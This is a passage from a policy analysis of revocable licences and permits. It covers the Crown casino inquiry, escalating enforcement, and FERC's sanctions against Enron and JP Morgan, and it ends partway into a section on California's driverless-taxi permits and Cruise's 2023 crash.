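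A public inquiry tested that worry in 2021, when it found Crown unfit to hold its licence. The Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024) summarizes the inquiry's findings. Crown had encouraged customers to gamble beyond their means, underpaid casino tax, and facilitated or ignored money laundering. It had also hindered its regulators, in part by giving them false and misleading information.

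The law at the time offered few useful sanctions. The regulator could censure Crown, vary its licence, fine it up to A$1 million, or suspend or cancel the licence. In *The path to suitability*, the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence dismissed a fine or a letter of censure as inadequate. Lawyers for Crown's directors had written to the responsible minister, saying that cancellation or suspension would put the company in default on its loans and threaten more than 11,000 jobs. The inquiry thought this was overstated because someone would buy a profitable casino and most staff would probably stay. But it accepted that nearby businesses could suffer while the casino was closed, in an economy already weakened by the pandemic.

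The inquiry gave more weight to its belief that Crown could reform. It recommended two years under a special manager, who could overrule Crown's directors while they continued to run the business. It decided against suspending the licence and putting an outside manager in charge, partly because the casino shared staff and premises with hotels and restaurants. It also worried that suspension would lower the price Crown's dominant shareholder could get for its stake, because it wanted that shareholder to leave.

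The threat of revocation can lose much of its force if owners can run a club disgracefully, make a great deal of money and then sell to somebody respectable who keeps the licence. The inquiry quoted an English appeal court on this danger, in a case about London gaming clubs. The private equity company Blackstone bought Crown for A$8.9 billion in June 2022, according to AAP's *D-day arrives for Crown after two-year licence reprieve*. The scandal may have reduced the price, but the old shareholders sold a company that still had its licence.

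Victoria also legislated that Crown would lose its licence automatically unless the regulator declared itself "clearly satisfied" by 14 April 2024 that the company was suitable, as VGCCC's *Crown Melbourne Ltd* (2024) explains. Inaction by the regulator, which ordinarily leaves a licence in place, would therefore have ended Crown's. Parliament raised the maximum fine to A$100 million, and the newly created VGCCC imposed fines totalling A$250 million for past misconduct.

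The VGCCC soon found that it had no workable way to remove Crown. Nobody had ever required the company to plan for a handover, and the law on appointing a replacement manager was inadequate. The regulator's response, which it called "Plan B", had several parts:

- Parliament strengthened the powers of a manager who would take over after a cancellation.
- The regulator hired an insolvency adviser who was ready to become that manager.
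- Crown and its owners agreed to keep providing the services that the casino shared with the rest of the group.

In *Crown Melbourne Ltd*, Fran Thorn (2024), who chaired the regulator, described Plan B as the "critical precondition" for finding Crown either suitable or unsuitable. She argued that the regulator could honestly find Crown suitable only if it was also able to find it unsuitable. Without a plan, nobody could have told whether Crown had earned its licence or the regulator had been afraid of the disruption.

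In March 2024 the VGCCC found Crown suitable to keep its licence. The regulator relied heavily on the special manager, who reported that Crown had remedied the failings exposed in 2021 but needed more time to change its culture. AAP reported that Thorn rejected the suggestion that cancellation had never been a real possibility, but she could not guarantee that Crown would lose its licence if it repeated its mistakes. She also faced questions about the lack of consequences for individuals, whom the regulator could not pursue once they had left the company. According to VGCCC's *Crown Casino*, the licence ends in November 2050 and the next review of Crown's suitability will take place in 2027.

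Crown's recovery is better evidence that a deadline can produce reform than that the threat of revocation prevents misconduct. The company had misbehaved for over a decade under a law that already allowed its licence to be cancelled. Even the deadline's effect is uncertain, because during the same two years Crown's owner, board and senior managers changed, the regulator fined it, and the special manager monitored it.

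### Starting with smaller sanctions

Before 2022, Crown's regulator had almost no options between a maximum fine of A$1 million and closing the casino. It first imposed the maximum fine on Crown for failing to vet junket operators, the agents who bring in wealthy gamblers, as VGCCC announced at the time. Crown, which later sold for billions, could easily absorb it.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued for a fuller range of sanctions in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension and finally revocation at the top. A regulator normally starts near the bottom, moves up when a company does not cooperate and moves back down when it reforms. Most cases end at the lower levels because companies know that the regulator can go higher. Ayres and Braithwaite also feared that treating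 every company as a cheat would alienate those that meant to comply.

The basic condition supports part of this argument. In the example, a one-period suspension costs the holder 9 in today's money, so a regulator that suspends every holder it catches deters gains only up to 0.9. A three-period suspension costs about 24 and deters gains up to 2.4, more than the 1.8 deterred by revocation in one case out of five. A milder sanction that the regulator always uses can therefore deter more than a harsher one that it usually avoids. The regulator could also keep revoking in one case out of five and restore the limit of 9 by adding a fine of 72 in every case. That fine is more than seven periods' profit, so a regulator with a low legal cap on fines could not impose it.

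The VGCCC has since used the lower levels of the pyramid. It censured Crown for 32 breaches of rules on gambling limits and player cards, according to VGCCC's *Reasons for Decision* (2025). It considered a fine but chose a letter, partly because Crown had reported 22 of the breaches itself and the cause was poor staff training. Two months later it fined Crown A$100,000 for a different contravention, according to VGCCC's *Decision and reasons for decision* (2025). These were small sanctions for limited breaches, so they do not show whether the regulator would now use the top of the pyramid for a serious breach.

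In Winston Harrington's 1988 model, a company that violates the rules faces closer scrutiny afterwards, which can make up for weak penalties. According to *Regulatory dealing*, Harrington was trying to explain why companies complied much of the time even though the EPA rarely pursued violators and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose compliance costs a plant 10 a period and the law limits fines to 30. The regulator divides plants into two groups:

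1. It inspects the lenient group in 10 per cent of periods. It does not fine violators there, but moves them to the strict group.
2. It inspects the strict group in 30 per cent of periods and fines violators 30. A plant that passes an inspection returns to the lenient group.

The expected fine in the strict group is 0.3 × 30 = 9, which is less than the compliance cost of 10, so the fine alone would not deter a violation. But a violator also gives up the chance to return to the lenient group, which is worth about 5.9 a period when δ = 0.9. The plant therefore complies while in the strict group.

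Over time, the plant spends a quarter of its periods in the strict group, and the regulator inspects it in 15 per cent of periods. If the regulator had spread the same inspections evenly, the expected fine would have been 4.5 and the plant would never have complied. The improvement is only partial, because the plant still violates the rules whenever it is in the lenient group. Those violations might be tolerable for a minor pollutant, but a regulator responsible for aircraft or nuclear plants could not accept them.

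Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's model in a laboratory by moving participants between two such groups. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which they explained by assuming that people make imperfect calculations. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results may not hold when companies' compliance costs differ and the regulator cannot observe them. Harrington had assumed identical companies with known costs.

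### Repeat violators of US air-pollution rules

The best estimate of what escalation achieves in practice comes from the enforcement of US air pollution rules. The EPA can designate a plant with serious or repeated violations as a high priority violator. The plant then faces more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs, and keeps that status until it resolves every outstanding violation, including minor ones.

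At a Texas oil refinery in 2011, for example, somebody closed a valve that should have stayed open. The pressure caused a leak of benzene and other pollutants, and regulators classified the plant as a high priority violator. When it had another small release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, they doubled the fine because of that status. They returned the plant to normal scrutiny in 2013, after it had invested twice in pollution control and monitoring.

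Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the value of this system from more than 2.3 million quarterly observations of individual plants between 2007 and 2013. They measured how the chances of inspections, violations and fines depended on a plant's status and history, then modelled a plant's choice between paying for pollution control now and facing regulatory costs later. They found the mix of costs that best reproduced the plants' actual behaviour, which let them simulate what the plants would do under other rules.

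Without escalation, pollution damages would be 164 per cent higher if total fines stayed the same. To keep damages at their actual level, regulators would have to raise total fines by 519 per cent. Escalation works because it concentrates pressure on plants that still have something to fix.

High priority status burdens a plant even without a fine. In a 2019 draft, Blundell and colleagues also estimated a simpler model that treated all plants' costs as identical. In that model, the status itself was as burdensome as a $10,900 fine every quarter, perhaps because it harmed a plant's standing with its neighbours. An investment in pollution control was as burdensome as a $480,000 fine.

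These figures come from simulations and depend on plants anticipating how regulators will respond. The study also concerns fines and inspections, not threats to revoke plants' permission to operate. But US regulators faced the same constraint as those in Victoria. Blundell and colleagues explain that closing plants over small infractions would undermine political support for the law, so the EPA benefits from getting plants to comply without many large penalties, which their results suggest it can do.

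### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

A regulator can also choose how much to check before it grants an authority and how much to check afterwards. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, modelled this choice for products that may turn out to be good or harmful. A company tests the product before launch, and everyone learns more once it is on the market. The company should launch if the evidence is good enough, and abandon or withdraw the product if the evidence is bad enough. Without regulation, however, it would launch immediately and never withdraw, because it earns the same profit whether or not the product harms other people.

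The right mix of remedies depends on how much a good product benefits people other than its maker. Suppose a good product earns the maker 10 and a bad one costs society 40.

If a good product benefits only its maker, the regulator can simply make the maker pay for all the harm a bad product causes. The maker then gains 10 from a good product and loses 40 from a bad one, the same as society does, so it makes the right decisions about testing, launch and withdrawal.

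If a good product is worth 30 to society, full liability discourages too much. At a 70 per cent chance that the product is good, the maker expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 and abandons it. Society would have expected 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 40 = 9. (This ignores what further tests might reveal.)

In the full model, Henry and colleagues find that the best policy depends on whether this wider benefit exceeds a threshold. Below it, the regulator should set approval and withdrawal standards at their ideal levels and add some liability, which stops companies from spending too much on testing unpromising products. Above it, the regulator should drop liability and make both standards more lenient, to encourage companies to develop products they would otherwise neglect.

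The threat of withdrawal and liability also affect a company differently, even if both lead it to remove a product at the same moment. Liability reduces what the company expects to earn while the product is on sale, so the company has less reason to spend money on testing. The threat of withdrawal does not reduce those earnings. If testing is cheap, the company tests for longer before launch to delay the day when bad news might force the product off the market.

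Henry and colleagues compare their results with existing practice. Makers of ordinary consumer products face little prior approval but substantial liability. Aircraft makers face lenient certification, some surveillance and substantial liability, while drug companies must run clinical trials but are rarely liable. During the Covid-19 pandemic, when a vaccine was expected to bring enormous benefits to others, several governments protected manufacturers from liability. When undoing an approved activity is expensive, a regulator may do better to promise not to reopen its decision. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, examine when a regulator should make this promise.

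The model assumes everyone sees the same evidence about the product, so it suits a case like Makena, the drug that failed its confirmatory trial, better than one like Volkswagen, where the company hid the evidence. The model also relies on liability, which is ineffective if the company cannot pay for the harm.

### Concealment and reluctance to revoke

Critics argue that harsh sanctions give holders more reason to hide gaming. In the basic example, a holder that games for one period faces an expected loss of 9. Halving its chance of detection would save it 4.5, so it would pay up to that amount for lawyers, false records or software that achieved this. If the sanction were a fine of 10, halving the chance of detection would save only 0.5. A harsher sanction can therefore reduce the probability of detection, on which its deterrent effect depends.

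The threat of revocation deters serious violations less if small ones can also cost a holder its licence. A holder that expects to lose its licence over a late report has no further licence to lose by committing fraud. The remedy, which economists call marginal deterrence, is to punish small violations lightly so that a holder always has a reason not to commit a larger one.

A regulator can treat concealment as a more serious violation than whatever the holder concealed. A lighter penalty for self-reporting then gives the holder a reason to disclose, while revocation remains available against those who deceive the regulator. A holder is still tempted to hide gaming serious enough to justify revocation even if confessed. In those cases, the regulator needs evidence that the holder does not control, such as road tests of cars or measurements by independently assigned auditors.

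Critics also say that regulators rarely revoke important licences, so holders have no reason to believe the threat. Rare use alone does not prove this, because a fully effective threat would never have to be carried out. What regulators do after finding serious misconduct is better evidence. In 2003, FERC imposed its first "death penalty" on a company already bankrupt, while the Victorian inquiry spared a working casino it had found unfit. Two cases cannot establish a rate, but a large holder could reasonably conclude from them that its size offers some protection.

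Smaller sanctions reduce this problem but don't remove it. A holder that knows the regulator will never go beyond a fine can keep gaming the rules whenever its gains exceed the fine. To make the threat of revocation believable, a regulator has to make revocation easier to carry out, mostly by arranging in advance who will serve the customers and how the staff will be paid. Victoria did this only after it had found Crown unfit, and the work took two years. If the state had required a handover plan when it granted the licence, the 2021 inquiry would have had one less reason to leave Crown in charge.

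## Proving the case and withdrawing the authority

A regulator that has arranged a replacement for a holder must still prove that the holder broke a condition. The regulator must tell the holder what it is accused of and give it a fair chance to respond, but customers may need protection before the holder responds. In the United States, the process usually begins with a show-cause order.

### The accusation and the burden of proof

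A show-cause order sets out the regulator's evidence and gives the holder a deadline to respond, but it does not decide the case. In March, FERC (2003) wrote only that the Enron companies "appear to have" gamed the market and hidden changes in their market shares, and it gave them 21 days to respond. Cities, utilities and Californian authorities then had 15 days to comment on Enron's answer. The Federal Power Act required FERC to set a date from which its decision could take effect, at least 60 days after it published notice of the case. FERC chose the earliest date allowed, to give customers the most protection.

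FERC revoked the authority 91 days after the show-cause order. It could move this fast because its staff had already investigated for 13 months, and it added their final report to the record.

The holder has to respond first, but it doesn't have to prove its innocence, because the Federal Power Act puts the burden of showing that a rate is unreasonable on FERC or whoever complains about it. Enron argued that FERC had not presented even a basic case. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, which bought power in the market, replied that Enron had offered no evidence against the staff's report. FERC took a similar view and treated the facts as undisputed. A holder that attacks only the legal reasoning in a show-cause order therefore risks conceding the facts.

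The burden of proof shifts to a holder that relies on an exception. For instance, under its duty of candour rule, FERC has to show that a seller's statement was false or misleading, and the seller then has to show that it took proper care to prevent the error.

### When a written record is enough

Enron wanted a trial-type hearing, in which it could demand documents and cross-examine witnesses. It argued that the accusations were vague and that important facts were in dispute. FERC replied that it could decide the case from written evidence because the outcome did not depend on anyone's motive, intent or credibility. Enron had seen the evidence and had been free to criticize it and submit its own.

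That answer is convincing on Enron's failure to report, which Enron did not deny. It is slightly less convincing on the gaming, because FERC relied on two former executives' guilty pleas, which concerned their intent. But cross-examining the executives was unlikely to change much.

Enron got a trial-type hearing in a related case, which allows a rough comparison. In January 1997 it had agreed to help run trading for El Paso Electric, a utility in Texas and New Mexico. In August 2002 FERC ordered a hearing on the arrangement, and an administrative law judge heard testimony and ruled in July 2003. FERC's *Order on Initial Decision and Consolidating Dockets* (2004) followed a year later, almost two years after the case began.

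The hearing showed that Enron had staffed El Paso Electric's real-time trading desk 16 hours each working day and 24 hours a day at weekends and on holidays, or 76 per cent of the time. Enron could decide when, to whom and at what price to sell the utility's power. It clearly knew about the reporting duty, because five days after signing that agreement it had notified FERC of a different change in status, its purchase of a majority interest in the Zond Corporation.

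FERC also sided with Enron on one point, reversing the judge's finding that the company should have filed the agreement itself for approval. On the central question, the judge and FERC both concluded, as in the written case, that Enron had gained control of a competitor's power and failed to report it. The fuller hearing made more difference to the money, because it produced an estimate of $32.5 million in profits for Enron to surrender.

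A federal appeals court accepted a written procedure in a more recent revocation. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone and data networks, had authorized the American subsidiary of China Telecom, a Chinese state-owned company, to carry communications. In 2007 the subsidiary promised to protect American customers' records and to tell the government about material changes. In 2020 several government departments recommended revocation on national security grounds. The subsidiary answered the show-cause order with a 72-page brief and later filed another 62 pages. The FCC revoked the subsidiary's authority in November 2021 and told it to stop the services by January 2022.

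China Telecom Americas (2022) argued that it should have had access to the government's evidence (discovery) and a hearing before a neutral adjudicator. Judge Edwards (2022), in *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, held that no statute, regulation, past practice or constitutional rule required more than the written hearing. The company did not dispute who owned it or what its equipment could do. The court found enough evidence that the Chinese government might use such companies for espionage, though the company called the danger speculative. The FCC had also found that the company broke its 2007 promises, partly by failing to notify the government of two applications. The court held that this alone justified revocation.

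A live hearing would be more useful if the case depended on whether a trader was lying about what she knew. The FCC's rules permit a written hearing when it can adequately resolve the factual disputes, and otherwise require the official in charge to consider live testimony.

### The right to a second chance

Many federal agencies must give a holder a chance to comply before they even begin proceedings to take away its licence. Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, requires them to do two things first:

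1. The agency tells the holder in writing which facts or conduct may justify withdrawal.
2. It gives the holder an opportunity to show that it complies with the law, or to start complying.

Neither step is required if the holder acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. The section covers suspension as well as revocation. It also prevents an agency from ending a licence for a continuing activity through delay, because a holder that applies for renewal on time keeps the licence until the agency decides.

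Under its *Opportunity for compliance* rule, for example, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives gives an explosives licensee the reasons for the proposed action and 15 days to respond with facts, arguments or a plan to correct the problem.

A chance to comply before revocation suits a holder that has missed an inspection or misunderstood a form. A holder that has concealed its conduct should not get the same chance, because it could cheat until the regulator noticed and then escape revocation by stopping. The exception for wilful conduct addresses this problem, and courts have read it broadly. In *Goodman v. Benson* (1961), a case about a commodity trader, the federal appeals court in Chicago counted both deliberate violations and careless disregard of the law as wilful.

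Enron claimed it was entitled to a second chance to keep both its electricity authority and its gas certificates. Two of its opponents, the city of Santa Clara and a public utility in Snohomish County, Washington, replied that its conduct was wilful and had endangered the public. Enron acknowledged that wilful conduct and danger to the public were exceptions to this entitlement.

FERC instead argued that it was "not revoking a license". It said that it was using its power to keep rates reasonable, and that market-based rate authority changes only how a seller's rates are set. This argument is weak for the gas certificates, because the Administrative Procedure Act defines a licence to include a "certificate" and any other "form of permission". The argument is stronger for electricity, where Enron could still have sold at cost-based rates. But the definition also covers part of a permission,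 and FERC itself called its decision a revocation of authority.

The wilfulness exception would have been a safer basis for the Enron ruling. Enron's executives had pleaded guilty to deliberate deception, so relying on the exception would not have raised doubts about the rights of honest sellers. In practice, FERC does give some sellers a second chance. It ordered one small company, ETHAN, to file an updated study of its market power, and revoked the company's authority five months later when it had not complied. FERC said that neither ETHAN's size nor its out-of-date contact list excused the failure, but that ETHAN could apply again.

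Enron also invoked bankruptcy law. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most proceedings against a company, so that creditors cannot rush to seize its assets. Enron argued that its permissions were among those assets and that any revocation without the bankruptcy court's consent would be void. FERC replied that the law exempts governments enforcing their regulatory powers, and that bankruptcy was not a "shield to protect market manipulation".

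Bankruptcy limits some revocations. In January 2003 the Supreme Court held that the FCC could not cancel the radio licences of NextWave, a bankrupt telephone company, just because it had failed to pay for them. A regulator may not use revocation to collect a debt ahead of other creditors. FERC was acting against Enron for deception and concealment, so this limit did not apply to its case.

### Suspension before a hearing

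Even 91 days is too long if a holder may be doing serious harm every day. The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's property without due process of law, and courts often treat a licence as property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court said the necessary procedure depends on how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and how much those safeguards would burden the government and the public.

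The court applied this approach to a licence in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). A horse trained by John Barchi finished second in a harness race in New York and then tested positive for a drug. Racing officials suspended Barchi's licence for 15 days without a hearing. State law presumed the trainer was responsible, though he could try to prove otherwise.

The court allowed the officials to suspend a trainer before a hearing, because the positive test gave them good grounds and the state had a strong interest in honest racing. But New York did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, and the officials could take up to 30 days after a hearing to decide. Barchi won on that point, because a trainer could serve his whole suspension before learning that he should never have received it.

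Suppose, for illustration, that a guilty holder would do $50,000 of harm a day while it waits for a hearing, and that suspension would cost an innocent holder $20,000 a day. If the evidence makes guilt 50 per cent likely, the expected cost is $25,000 a day for waiting and $10,000 a day for suspending, so the regulator should suspend. Waiting is better only if the chance of guilt is below about 29 per cent.

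A prompt hearing reduces the cost of a mistaken suspension, which weakens the holder's objection to being suspended before the hearing. On these figures, at even odds, suspension before a hearing imposes an expected cost on an innocent holder of $300,000 if the hearing takes 30 days, but only $50,000 if it takes five.

### Revocation, fines and juries

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court made it harder for some agencies to impose fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission had tried George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, for fraud before its own judge, fined him and his firm $300,000 and barred him from parts of the industry. The court held that he was entitled to a jury because the accusation resembled an ordinary fraud claim and the fine, which was meant to punish and deter, was the kind of remedy that courts of law had traditionally imposed.

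The decision was about the fine and did not settle whether a licence holder can demand a jury before an agency revokes the licence. Two things suggest that the holder can't. The court preserved an exception for "public rights", which has covered things the government grants, such as pensions and patents. And in 1938, in *Helvering v. Mitchell*, it described "revocation of a privilege voluntarily granted" as typically not punitive. That case concerned a tax penalty and double jeopardy, so it supports the point only indirectly.

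A holder could answer that regulators describe revocation as punishment, as FERC's commissioners did when they spoke of a "death penalty" for Enron. An agency that wants to keep these cases away from juries would do better to explain why it can no longer trust the holder with the permission.

FERC has continued to seek large sums since *Jarkesy*. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion* (2026) describes a case that also began with a show-cause order. FERC concluded that the company had sold two regional grid operators energy savings it did not own or control. Under the Federal Power Act, a company facing such a charge can have a federal district court examine the facts and the law afresh. When FERC revokes an authority, an appeals court considers only whether the decision was reasonable and supported by substantial evidence. This easier review gives an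 agency a reason to choose revocation even where a fine would fit the offence better.

### How FERC closed down Enron's authority

Once FERC had decided against Enron, it had to choose which of Enron's many subsidiaries the decision would cover. Several said they had taken no part in the misconduct. FERC held all the wholly owned and majority-owned companies in the case responsible for one another, because Enron's managers had ignored the boundaries between them. For example, traders employed by Enron Power Marketing controlled the software that set prices on EnronOnline, while their company was routinely a party to the trades.

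FERC spared two gas companies. Enron owned half of Citrus Trading, which mainly supplied customers in Florida under long-term contracts and said it had never traded on EnronOnline. Enron held about 40 per cent of Bridgeline, which could sell gas only in Louisiana and which the staff's report did not mention. FERC said only that the facts did not persuade it to treat these companies like the others. It did not say whether the deciding factor was Enron's smaller stake or the lack of evidence against them, so other part-owned companies have little guidance.

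Enron had warned that revocation would disrupt its efforts to wind up its contracts and hurt innocent customers. FERC responded with wind-down authorizations, which let some companies finish their existing business but not take on new business.

| Enron company | What it still had | What FERC allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Enron Power Marketing | No continuing business that it had identified | Nothing: it lost its electricity authority at once |
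| Enron Energy Services | About $8.6 million of gas held by pipelines and local distributors | Sale of its remaining gas assets, with a progress report every 30 days; it lost its electricity authority at once |
| Enron North America | About $4 million in gas balances, and two continuing service commitments | Those activities only, with a progress report every 30 days |
| ENA Upstream | Gas positions worth $200,000 to $500,000 | Sales until 31 December 2003 |
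| Enron Compression Services | Contracts to run pipeline compressor stations, the longest until 2022 | Sale of the gas it received as payment |
| Enron Canada and Enron MW | No open gas positions | Nothing |

FERC based each company's terms on the needs that company had described. Enron Power Marketing received no wind-down period because it had argued only that FERC could not lawfully revoke its authority without giving it a second chance. Enron Compression Services' contracts would have let it keep selling gas for another 19 years during its wind-down, so the limit on what it could sell mattered more than any deadline.

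### JP Morgan's six-month suspension

FERC sanctioned JP Morgan's energy-trading unit less severely than Enron, but the unit was still in business. In 2011 the market monitor at California's grid operator asked JP Morgan about its bids and then referred the matter to FERC. Under the operator's rules, the monitor had to stop its own investigation after the referral unless FERC's staff expressly directed it to continue. The staff did so and told JP Morgan's lawyers by email in June and July. In October they sent copies to the company itself.

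JP Morgan kept telling the monitor that its answers were voluntary. It appealed when the grid operator fined it $486,000 for handing over documents late. In a formal complaint to FERC in May 2012, it said nobody had informed it of any direction to the monitor. But three days earlier, one of its lawyers had replied to another such email from FERC's staff and assumed that the staff were using the rule in question.

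FERC's *Order Suspending Market-Based Rate Authority* (2012) found that JP Morgan had broken the duty of candour four times. The company said that its lawyers had forgotten or misunderstood emails, and that it had taken proper care by hiring experienced law firms. FERC answered that the duty does not depend on intent and that relying on lawyers' memories is not proper care. Nearly every company that deals with FERC has lawyers, so if hiring them were enough, the exception for proper care would excuse almost everybody.

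The company's representatives had given sworn statements that they did not recall the emails or had misread them. FERC found these statements "not credible" without hearing the representatives in person. It did not need that finding to establish the violation, but it relied on JP Morgan's bad faith to justify such a severe sanction. A live hearing would have been a fairer way to decide whether the company had acted in bad faith, though the lawyer's email would have been hard to explain away.

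Commissioner Cheryl LaFleur dissented for another reason. She thought JP Morgan's statements were arguments in a dispute over documents, unrelated to its conduct in the market. FERC had said it would not revoke an authority for violating a transmission tariff unless the violation was connected to that authority, and LaFleur wanted to apply the same limit here. She would have left the statements to the continuing investigation of JP Morgan's bids, where they could have increased any fine.

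The majority replied that the limit applied only to tariff violations, and that a connection existed anyway because FERC relies on sellers to tell the truth. The second reply is persuasive in this case because the monitor was investigating whether JP Morgan was abusing its market-based rates, and the company's false statements obstructed that inquiry. But if every false statement to FERC is connected with a seller's authority, requiring a connection excludes very little, and LaFleur was right that sellers need clearer rules about which statements could lead FERC to withdraw their authority.

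The grid operator supported serious sanctions but warned that it needed the power stations JP Morgan controlled. FERC therefore delayed the suspension by four and a half months, until 1 April 2013. For the next six months JP Morgan could offer power only without a price or at a price of zero, so it could not try to raise the market price. FERC capped JP Morgan's payment at the local market price or a cost-based estimate, whichever was higher. The power stations could keep running, which removed the main practical objection to the sanction.

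The suspension did not cover a JP Morgan subsidiary that had rights to the output of some Californian power stations. The grid operator feared that JP Morgan might use the subsidiary to get round the order, but FERC declined to add it because there was no evidence that the subsidiary had misled anybody. FERC had not exempted Enron's affiliates, but in that case it had evidence that Enron used them interchangeably.

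The Los Angeles Times' *JPMorgan faces the nuclear option* observed that the company could lose millions of dollars in profit. The investigation of its bids ended separately, in a settlement that FERC (2013) approved in July while the suspension was still running. JP Morgan paid $410 million under the settlement.

### Past sales and unfinished contracts

When FERC revokes a company's authority to sell at market prices, the company can't make new sales at those prices, but its past sales remain valid. Some of Enron's customers wanted FERC to revoke Enron's authority retroactively. A regulator can go further still and treat a permission obtained by deception as void from the start.

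FERC revoked the authority only from that point on and recovered past profits separately. In its 2004 order, FERC explained that neither step cancels the holder's contracts, and that a seller that has to surrender profits may still keep enough to cover its costs. It also said that Enron might have to surrender its profits on all wholesale power sales in the western states from January 1997 to June 2003. FERC staff later recommended that Enron surrender more than $1.6 billion.

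In a hypothetical case, a seller buys power at $40 per megawatt-hour and has sold 10,000 megawatt-hours at $60 while deceiving the regulator. It has also promised to deliver another 10,000 at the same price next year. Under FERC's approach, the seller surrenders its past profit of $200,000, and its customers keep their contracts.

If the regulator instead treats the permission as void, and this voids the contracts too, the effect on customers depends on the market price. If it has risen to $90, they must pay $300,000 more to replace the power they were promised. If it has fallen to $30, they save $300,000 and the seller loses a profitable deal. Innocent customers can therefore lose money because of the seller's deception. Contract law usually avoids this by letting a fraud victim choose whether to keep the contract, and a regulator could give customers the same choice.

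Prospective revocation can also leave customers worse off than they expect. Santa Clara had agreed to buy power from Enron for nine years, and said that Enron stopped delivering within the first year and then demanded a payment for ending the contract early. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress gave FERC the exclusive power to decide whether western buyers owed such payments to a seller that had manipulated the market and lost its authority. When the seller is bankrupt, repaying its customers also leaves less money for its other creditors.

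A product regulator can rule that its approval never covered what the company sold, which has an effect similar to voiding the permission. The EPA did this with Volkswagen's diesels. The owners, who had done nothing wrong, could keep driving, and Volkswagen had to offer to buy many of the cars back, which protected customers because the company could afford it.

### Getting the authority back

JP Morgan regained its authority when the six months ended, without having to show that anything had changed. Enron would have had to apply again, but FERC set no waiting period and did not say what a new applicant would have to prove. The aircraft manufacturer Boeing had to earn its powers back in stages.

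The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some companies carry out official checks on its behalf. A unit inside Boeing could issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA took this power back for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the larger 787 in 2022, because of production faults (FAA, 2025). Boeing kept its other delegated powers. The FAA could withdraw this one without halting production because its own inspectors took over issuing the certificates.

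The FAA had already tried to return the power to Boeing in 2023. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had used no objective criteria. Problems in 737 inspections were increasing, and the FAA had based its 787 decision on only three inspections. The plan stopped after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

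On 29 September 2025, the FAA tried again to return Boeing's power to issue certificates. Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, so that the FAA could compare the results. The FAA (2026) reported that production quality over eight months was comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. It returned the power for all aircraft of both types on 20 July 2026 and said that it would continue its inspections and audits.

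This is a better basis for reinstatement than a promise to improve, because it tests the holder at the task it wants back. But it has the same weakness as air-pollution monitors that run on a published schedule. Boeing knew which weeks were its own and which were the FAA's, so it could have taken more care in some weeks than in others. The FAA could have prevented this by waiting until Boeing had finished each aircraft and then choosing at random who would inspect it.

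## AI systems already operating on revocable permits

Driverless taxis are the fullest example of AI operating under conditional authority. In 2023 California suspended one company's permits, partly because the company had not told regulators everything about a crash. In 2026 it barred another company's cars from freeways because they kept driving into roadworks. In both cases the company held the permit and had to answer for what its software did.

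### California's two permits

A company needs permission from two state agencies to run driverless taxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may use public roads without a driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry the public and charge fares. The CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19144* lists an active DMV deployment permit among the requirements, so a company that loses its DMV permit can't carry passengers either.

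The DMV permit alone is not enough to start a service. In November 2025 the DMV let Waymo operate throughout the San Francisco Bay Area and nearly all of southern California. Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval to start a service in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

The DMV grants permission in steps. A manufacturer first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies for deployment (public use). Rules the DMV approved in April 2026 require each testing phase to cover at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

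An application must also state the "operational design domain", the roads and conditions for which the manufacturer designed the cars. The text that the California DMV proposed in 2025 required manufacturers to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside this domain. A car company can build that limit into the product, whereas FERC could only tell Enron which limits to respect.

Testing before the DMV grants a permit will miss rare events. If a car's software badly handles a kind of crash that happens once in 5 million miles, 50,000 miles of testing has about a 1 per cent chance of including one. The DMV therefore has to learn about such crashes after deployment, and much of its information comes from the company.

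### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, won approval from the California Public Utilities Commission in August 2023 to expand its driverless taxi service in San Francisco. Later that month, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the California Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street at Fifth and Market and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers Cruise later hired found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump, because a stationary car blocks traffic, but it was dangerous with a person under the car.

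Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, that it learned of the dragging from another government agency, and that it received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise said it had promptly shared the full video with the DMV, the CPUC and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator.

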